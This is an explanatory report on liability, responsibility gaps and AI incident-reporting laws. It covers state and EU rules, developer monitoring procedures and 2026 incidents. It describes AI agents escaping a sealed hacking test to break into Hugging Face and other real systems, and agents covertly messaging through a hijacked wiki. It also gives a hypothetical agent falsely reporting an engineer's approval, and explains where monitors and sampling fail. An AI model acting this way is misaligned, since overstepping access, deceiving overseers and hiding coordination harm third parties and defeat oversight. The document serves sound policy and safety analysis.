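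The larger obstacle is that the directive covers only certain kinds of damage. Only natural persons can claim, so the company cannot. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy, and its preamble distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data. Hospital staff whose details the intruder copied would have to rely on the GDPR instead.

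The result would change if the intruder had used the administrator account to shut down a hospital's systems and a patient had been injured. The patient could sue the maker of the triage agent, and several of the directive's rules would help the claim.

- When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account its failure to do so.
- The manufacturer may have to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if it refuses.
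- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect was likely.
- The intruder's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and neither does a cap in the contract with the hospital's supplier.

In its defence, the manufacturer could try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. The existence of a better product, such as a newer agent that misses fewer incidents, would not by itself make the older one defective. The definition of "manufacturer" also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a company that built its own triage agent could be the defendant.

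The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Business customers therefore still depend largely on the contract terms they can negotiate.

### The insurer

A cyber insurance policy typically pays for investigators, lawyers, letters to affected people and some legal claims. It pays regulators' fines only where national law allows a company to insure against them, and several European countries restrict this.

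An insurer can also refuse to pay if the company misdescribed its security. In 2022 the US insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. The company in the example could face the same argument if it had told its insurer that people reviewed its alerts around the clock.

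Insurance policies may also exclude losses connected with AI. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion of this kind for directors' and professional liability policies. Under such an exclusion, a director's insurance might not cover a missed report involving an AI triage agent.

### Whether automation leaves nobody responsible

Legal liability determines who pays or faces punishment. Accountability also requires someone to explain what happened, justify it and accept the consequences. If the example company paid a $40 million fine, its shareholders would bear the cost, and the hospitals might still not know why nobody noticed the theft.

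The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some machines leave nobody responsible. His argument has three steps.

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour to a sufficient degree.
2. A machine that learns from its own experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control.
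3. For some harms, therefore, nobody is responsible, and society must either stop using such machines or accept the gap.

A triage agent built on a language model usually does not learn while it works, but the second step still applies because the people who ran the SOC could not have predicted that the agent would dismiss this login.

Other writers worry more about blame falling on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which the operators and pilots received much of the criticism. An analyst who formally approves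 thousands of closures a day also has limited control over the system and is likely to be blamed when it misses an incident.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that there are several gaps with different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it would be fair to blame | Everyone followed the procedure, and nobody knew of the theft |
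| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain to others what happened and why | Nobody can say why the agent called the login harmless |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain decisions to citizens | A public hospital cannot tell its staff why its supplier missed the theft |
| Active responsibility | People who know what they must prevent and are able and motivated to do it | Managers see an empty queue and have no reason to check the closures |

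Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new technology. These practices include blaming people, demanding reasons and requiring people to change their behaviour. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, as can also happen when no machine is involved, and that in other cases the people who designed, built or regulated a machine with unacceptable risks are indirectly to blame.

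On this view, the managers who deployed the triage agent remain answerable for that decision. They decided how many of its closures to recheck and could have switched it off. Someone who accepts 95% recall can predict dozens of misses a year, even though the managers could not have predicted the verdict on day 1. We likewise hold hospital managers answerable for understaffing a ward even though they cannot predict which patient will suffer.

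This is a convincing reply to Matthias, at least where somebody made an informed decision, but less so where nobody did. In some of the many SOCs that use AI outside any defined workflow, analysts may have just begun accepting its verdicts. Senior managers are still answerable for letting that happen, but the charge against them is neglect, which is vaguer and easier to spread among many people.

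### Which gaps remain in the example

**The company may be unable to explain why the agent closed an alert.** The log may show what the agent searched for and the reasons it wrote down, but those may not be the real reasons. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that hints in a prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. If the company still has the same model and records, it can rerun the alert, changing one detail at a time, to see what changes the verdict. If the vendor has retired the model, the company may never learn why the alert was closed.

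This gap is narrower than it looks, because a human analyst might not remember a login from three weeks earlier either. The hospitals can also ask the company why it let an AI close such alerts without review, which is a more useful question and one its managers should be able to answer.

**The responsible person lacked control.** A company can name someone as responsible for the AI's closures without giving that person the time or authority to change anything. Examples are the analyst with 2,700 closures to approve and a security chief who asked for money to recheck closures and did not get it. In both cases somebody did have control, usually whoever set the budget, so Tigard's reply succeeds in principle. In practice, an internal inquiry may look no further than the person named on the ticket, especially if the people who set the budget also commission the inquiry. In Europe, NIS2 makes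 this kind of inquiry harder by requiring the management body itself to approve and oversee the security measures.

**The harmed people never learn of the incident.** Without the researcher's call on day 24, there might have been no claim, investigation or fine. The managers would still have been answerable in principle, but nobody would have known to question them. If outsiders expose one in ten such incidents, a fine the size of Booking.com's costs a company an average of €47,500 per incident. A company that expected one such incident a year would save about twice that by choosing the cheapest of the simpler triage agents over AIDA.

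Victims may not learn of a breach even after the company discovers it. Under Article 34 of the GDPR, an organisation must inform the people affected only when the risk to them is likely to be high, and the theft in the example was scored as medium. The company could notify the authority on time and the hospital staff might still hear nothing. An employee who lost money to a convincing false email in the meantime would have no reason to connect the loss with a login that an AI had dismissed at another company.

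## What AI developers must report and how they detect incidents

The company that trained the model behind a triage agent would not have to tell a regulator that the agent had dismissed a real theft. Laws on AI developers require them to report only much more serious events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Developers learn of these events much as other companies learn of intrusions. Monitors flag suspicious behaviour, people investigate the flags, and someone decides whether to file a report.

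### Who must report, and how quickly

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law, SB 53, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. The reporting rules of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, takes effect the same day, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

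Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice specifies how many days providers have to report.

| Law | Deadline | Starts when the developer | Recipient |
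|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | A state agency and the Attorney General |
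| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A chatbot user's threat to kill someone would not normally trigger this deadline, however urgent the danger, because it would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

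From January 2027, a developer whose models operate in California, New York and Illinois will in practice have 72 hours to report an incident. If it confirms one at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 4, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, while California allows it until January 19.

A developer in New York or Illinois cannot gain time by delaying a formal decision that an incident has occurred. Unlike the SEC's deadline, the deadline in these states also starts once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has. Neither state law settles whether a developer has "learned" facts that a monitor recorded but nobody read. The arguments about a company's knowledge of its own security alerts apply here too.

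The first report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description, and the developer can amend it later. Members of the public can also report incidents, so California does not depend entirely on developers noticing their own. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from the public and developers.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

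The three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). It is any of the following:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
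- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

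Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. If a spy copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident, even though the spy could run the model without the developer's safeguards. NIS2, by comparison, covers security incidents that are "capable of causing" severe disruption.

Requiring harm fits poorly with California's stated reasons for the law. The legislature wanted timely reports so that the state could respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. The state will very probably already know about a model that has contributed to 50 deaths. Only the deception category can give the state a warning before anyone is hurt, and is also the hardest of the four to apply.

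### Why the deception category needs judgement

The deception category has four conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

reportable = deceptive techniques AND an attempt to subvert controls or monitoring AND NOT an evaluation designed to elicit this AND materially increased catastrophic risk

This test resembles DORA's test for major incidents at banks, but nearly every input here is a judgement, whereas a bank can use numbers for most of DORA's inputs.

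Suppose a developer requires its coding agents to get a person's approval before they change shared software. One agent makes a change without approval and writes in its summary that an engineer approved it. The statement is false, but the agent may have confused this change with another that the engineer did approve. Before calling the statement deceptive, the developer has to decide what led the agent to make it. The agent's written reasoning may help, but Turpin and colleagues found that such reasoning can omit what influenced a model's answer.

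The developer then has to decide whether the agent tried to get around the approval rule or merely failed to follow it. If the agent's reasoning included a plan to avoid the engineer, that would be strong evidence of an attempt. Otherwise, investigators would have to infer any intent from the agent's actions.

The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior". A company that tests whether a model will lie to its supervisors therefore need not report the lies, but it has a weaker claim to the exception if the model deceives its staff during a test of hacking skills. Arnold and Llerena draw this distinction in discussing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a hacking test.

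They consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy, and a calculation shows why. Suppose the developer had estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that the model would contribute to a catastrophe, and the false approval leads it to raise the estimate to 1 in 50,000. The risk has doubled but remains very small. The statute doesn't specify whether "materially increased" refers to the ratio or the absolute change, or which baseline the developer should use. Even if it did, few developers could defend either estimate to within a factor of ten.

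Two competent teams could therefore study the same logs and disagree about whether the law requires a report. The developer decides first, and if it thinks an incident falls just short of the reporting threshold, the reporting rules don't require it to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require this judgment too early, since a developer often cannot tell whether an incident indicates greater risk until someone has investigated it, and reporting is supposed to bring out that information.

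A broader definition would bring in more reports, and Takáts's work on banks suggests that an agency can receive so many weak reports that it overlooks the important ones. This concern is weaker here because only a few companies train frontier models, and a short notice takes them little effort. An agency with a few knowledgeable staff could probably read every report about unexplained deception, although it might struggle if developers forwarded every flag from their monitors.

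### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU defines a serious incident by the harm that results. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the definition covers incidents that lead to the death of even one person, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

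The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets the deadlines. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety chapter with other experts.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
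| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach is shorter than for a death, probably because an early warning can still stop an attack from spreading. The code also lists breaches separately, although the Act's definition doesn't, so a developer that follows the code would report stolen model weights even if no one had been hurt.

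ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, explains that the two-day deadline also applies if a developer only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. After the first report, the developer must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, which is far more than the states require.

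The EU and state definitions overlap only partly. If someone died after following a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, the developer might have to report the death in the EU. In California it would probably not have to, because no one had stolen the model's weights or lost control of the model. The false approval in the earlier example caused no harm, so it would not be a serious incident in the EU. A state might still require a report if the developer concluded that the false approval showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

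The state laws and the AI Act also differ on unreleased models. The state laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so they cover models that have not been released. The AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer may therefore have no duty under the AI Act to report an incident during early testing, even if it would have to report the same incident after release.

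The code also requires signatories to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants companies to keep records before anything goes wrong because, by the time they learn of an incident, information about what led to it may be scattered or overwritten. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

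OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Article 55 still applies to Meta if it offers such a model in the EU, though it can show compliance in other ways. Meta's deadline, however, is the Act's "without undue delay", so a dispute over a late report would start with what that phrase means.

### Penalties and powers to investigate

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report. Illinois allows up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York has the same limits as Illinois, according to the New York State Senate's bill *A. 9449*. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty sections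 do not apply to them.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in each state.

A state penalty of $1 million might still be enough to encourage prompt reporting if reporting costs the developer little. By the earlier calculation, if outsiders expose 40% of unreported incidents, prompt reporting is cheaper than risking the penalty as long as a report costs less than about $667,000. If they expose only 10%, the limit falls to about $111,000. The states keep these reports confidential, which lowers the cost by sparing the developer much of the embarrassment. But outsiders may be very unlikely to expose an incident inside a developer's own research systems.

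Investigative powers differ even more than the fines. The Commission can request information from a developer and obtain access to its models. These powers were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the states, the agency that receives a report must review it, but the reporting sections do not authorise the agency to inspect a developer's logs or question its staff. An attorney general who suspected a developer of concealing an incident would have to rely mainly on general investigative powers. New York's office can, however, write rules requiring more information after an incident. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it gives officials access to the auditors' reports with some redactions.

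The state laws also make some of a developer's promises legally enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. In California, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to report an incident.

### From an alert to a report at OpenAI

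OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's framework under California's law and a public summary of its framework under the EU code. It treats detection and triage, investigation, and the decision on whether to report externally as separate steps.

OpenAI can learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator, the press or a review of activity on or off its platform. Staff then follow an internal response plan to decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. Response teams investigate the cause, scope and effects. OpenAI separately analyses whether any law requires a report.

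The internal plan deliberately defines an incident more broadly than the reporting laws do. This is sensible because staff can investigate strange behaviour without first deciding whether it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The framework commits OpenAI to sending reports on time but does not specify who decides whether an incident is reportable. It also bases the contents of a report on the investigation, which may take longer than the 72 hours New York and Illinois will allow.

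Much of the automated detection relies on AI models. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system in which a model reviews the work of the company's internal coding agents and passes suspicious cases to people, much like a triage agent in a security operations center (SOC).

In August 2026, after its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI published a plan to extend its monitoring of AI agents. The monitors check an agent's actions and available chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem) for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. Until then, monitoring had focused mainly on internal coding rather than research work such as training and testing models. OpenAI now aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

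That expansion could matter more than a better monitor, because even a perfect monitor would miss misbehaviour in work it did not cover. TD Bank's software similarly missed misbehaviour in the transactions it excluded.

The plan also sets time limits for the people who receive alerts. Combined with the framework, it assigns the decisions as follows.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
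| Detection | A monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and flags concerning activity | A model, although staff and outsiders can also raise a case |
| Notification | The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes, and pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts | Software, using severity rules that OpenAI is still developing |
| Triage | Paged staff check whether the alert is false | People |
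| Pause | Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | People; OpenAI is also working on an automatic stop for evaluations if nobody responds |
| Investigation | Response teams establish the cause, scope and effects | People |
| External reporting | OpenAI compares the incident with the reporting laws | People, although the framework names no role |

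If everyone met these targets, a severe alert would lead to a pause or be ruled a false alarm within about an hour of the monitor raising it, not counting the time the monitor takes to detect the activity.

OpenAI's rule for pausing improves on the usual practice in security operations centers (SOCs), where staff may close an alert that nobody can explain. Under OpenAI's rule, staff who are uncertain should stop the activity. AIDA's rule for closing alerts has a similar bias towards caution.

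The rule protects only against mistakes people make after the monitor raises an alert. If the monitor classifies a dangerous session as harmless, nobody gets paged and the 30 minutes never start. The plan sets targets for speed but not for recall. False alarms could also weaken the rule, because staff who have stopped several important experiments for nothing will find it easier to dismiss the next alert as false.

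OpenAI also promises to clarify who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected companies and approve a restart. Its list of examples does not include who decides whether to notify a regulator. The 30-minute target appears in a technical report. Unless OpenAI adds it to its published framework, where promises carry more legal weight, missing the target would probably not violate California's law by itself.

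### Procedures at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

California's law also requires other large frontier developers to describe their incident procedures. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers the company's response to safety incidents. Anthropic also relies on its staff to raise concerns. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, let employees anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to a designated officer, who would decide what to do.

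In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool that helps detect misuse by customers. A Claude model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so that staff can notice a pattern, such as a network of accounts producing spam, without reading every conversation. People then decide whether a group needs investigation. Clio is meant to find patterns across many users, whereas OpenAI's monitors look for a single misbehaving agent.

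The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposes automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard once the model becomes capable of certain kinds of deceptive planning. Separately, the company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. People have to assess whether a model meets that condition. A model could meet it without having caused any incident, and an incident might reveal poor security without revealing a new capability.

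Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 mainly governs whether the company should continue to develop or release a model, based on the catastrophic outcomes the model could enable. People make these decisions, usually before release. Neither Meta's document nor Google DeepMind's sets a time limit for responding to a monitor's alert, so an outsider could not use them to judge whether either company had responded too slowly.

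### What the public will learn

All three states exempt critical safety incident reports from their public-records laws. They will publish only anonymous, aggregated information once a year, starting on January 1, 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by the start of 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier developers, even these summaries may have to leave out a good deal to avoid identifying one.

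More detailed information depends largely on what developers choose to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a process for disclosing incidents, with targets of six and twelve business days. Both targets are much longer than the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois, and twelve business days last at least 16 calendar days, one more than California allows for a report to the state. OpenAI therefore has to decide separately, and sooner, whether an incident is legally reportable, and the public may not learn what it decided.

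## What the AI developers' incidents of 2026 show about detection and reporting

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents broke into or misused other organisations' computer systems. The dates they published, together with press reports and government documents, show where warnings were lost before they led to a report. In most cases, either nobody was monitoring the agents at the time or people saw a warning and misjudged it. The last case in the table concerns a ChatGPT user, not an agent.

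| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | Who judged it | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face; OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since about May 26 | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let a test continue on June 27 | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |
| Three Anthropic incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in a review on July 23–24 | Anthropic | Anthropic began notifying those affected on July 27 and published on July 30 |
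| Fourth Anthropic incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic | September |
| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | OpenAI, by August 12 | OpenAI's security team | September 10 |
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers | OpenAI, which called it misalignment | OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Outside researchers | OpenAI, which could not confirm an attack | September; the European Commission had no formal report by September 18 |
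| Tumbler Ridge account | 2025 | OpenAI's automated tools and staff | OpenAI's staff, who banned the user | After a shooting in February 2026 |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. Agents running on two of its models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. They ran their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

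OpenAI had received at least three warnings by then, according to its August technical report. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a shared service to exchange messages, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. This was 46 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face.

On June 27, 14 days before the break-in, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. But agents in a hacking test can be expected to scan networks, so identifying the source did not establish whether the test was still contained.

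The third warning came on July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked an internal service offline. Responders found signs that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it down, made fixes and told the software's developer about the flaw. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why this mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

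Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, then disclosed it publicly on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on July 19. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The alert did not depend on Hugging Face's disclosure, so OpenAI might have made the connection without it, but by then the break-in had been over for six days.

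According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. People made the important decisions in each case. The tool that raised the alert on June 27 worked, but staff decided that the alert did not require them to stop the test.

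### Tests that nobody was watching

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests on July 23. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside partner had built the test environments, which were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access.

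In the incident that Anthropic considered the most serious, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on July 27, three days after finding the incidents. The two it managed to contact had not noticed anything, so these break-ins might have gone undetected without the review.

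The evidence had been in Anthropic's records since April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, Anthropic explained that its expanded monitoring had left out evaluations, particularly third-party ones. The company watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

Sampling was unlikely to find these incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic has not published the share it sampled.

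The first review was also incomplete, because the AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set of them. Anthropic found these in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, according to an assessment it published in September. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it selected, just under 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

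Finding all four is encouraging but does not establish high recall. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). All four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of problem. The first scan would have missed any harm that left no sign of internet access.

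Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents also changed. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the incidents involved two forms of misalignment (model behaviour that the developer did not intend). The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

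California's 15-day limit would have required a company to report by August 8, when the milder interpretation was still official. This is a good reason for laws to let developers amend their first report. It also shows how uncertain an early judgement about deception can be, although Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

### Events that did not look like incidents

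In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They made about 18,000 posts over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. The company called it a case of misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such events. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

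The agents altered someone else's website thousands of times, which is at least a breach of its integrity, and they found a way to coordinate that their developer had not provided. Nobody has shown that they stole anything or caused measurable harm, so someone who asked only whether there had been a break-in or a loss could reasonably have decided that this was an interesting research finding and not an incident. But the agents' way of coordinating later played a part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

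Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case to the European Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), which quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, reports that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI by September 7. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says this report concerned the wiki. However, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, says OpenAI had not reported the case. The spokesman's confirmation makes it more likely that a report existed, but the conflict is unresolved.

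The second case concerns RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. In September, independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the EU's AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

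OpenAI probably had nothing to report if its account is right. Even if the researchers are right, the case may not have been a "serious incident", because an attempted attack can happen without causing any of the harms the law lists. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, since it did report the Hugging Face breach, the most serious of its known incidents.

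### Twelve weeks to notify an Australian agency

In the Medicare case, the delay continued after OpenAI knew what had happened. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or other personal information.

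Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10. It therefore took OpenAI 54 days to document the break-in and another 29 to email the agency, 83 days in total.

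Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but it would not have shortened the second, because OpenAI's security team already knew. Sorting the results of such a large review takes time, and OpenAI may have handled cases with worse consequences first. Still, a 72-hour limit starting on August 12 would have expired on August 15. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic began within three days to notify the organisations it had identified.

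Staff at Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it, during a daily check of the agency's inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability", although it also explained that a model had used the flaw to read files on the server. Agency staff spent several days confirming that the flaw existed, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the case nine days after OpenAI sent the email. They might have learned sooner if the subject line had mentioned an intrusion, since agencies routinely receive reports of flaws that nobody has exploited.

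### An account that OpenAI did not refer to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user after its automated tools and investigators flagged the user's account for violent content. Staff considered telling the Canadian police but concluded that the account did not meet the company's standard for a referral, which was a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the police and gave this explanation of its decision.

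The automated tools had flagged the account, but people decided not to pass the information on. That decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because many users write violent things and very few go on to kill anyone. The incident-reporting laws for AI developers did not cover the decision. This is still the most serious case here of information going unreported because people judged that it fell below a threshold.

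### How these failures compare with those in other industries

Banks and other companies have made most of these mistakes before.

| Failure | AI developers | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was watching | Anthropic reviewed only a sample of transcripts from most of its evaluations | TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored |
| People dismissed a correct alert | OpenAI's staff let the test continue on June 27 | R.R. Donnelley's security contractor reviewed at least 20 related alerts without escalating them |
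| Staff noticed, but the people in charge did not understand or did not hear | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages in May | A Westpac employee noticed missing reports nine months before the responsible executive learned of them |
| Notice came late | OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about a documented break-in | Booking.com reported a data breach 22 days late |

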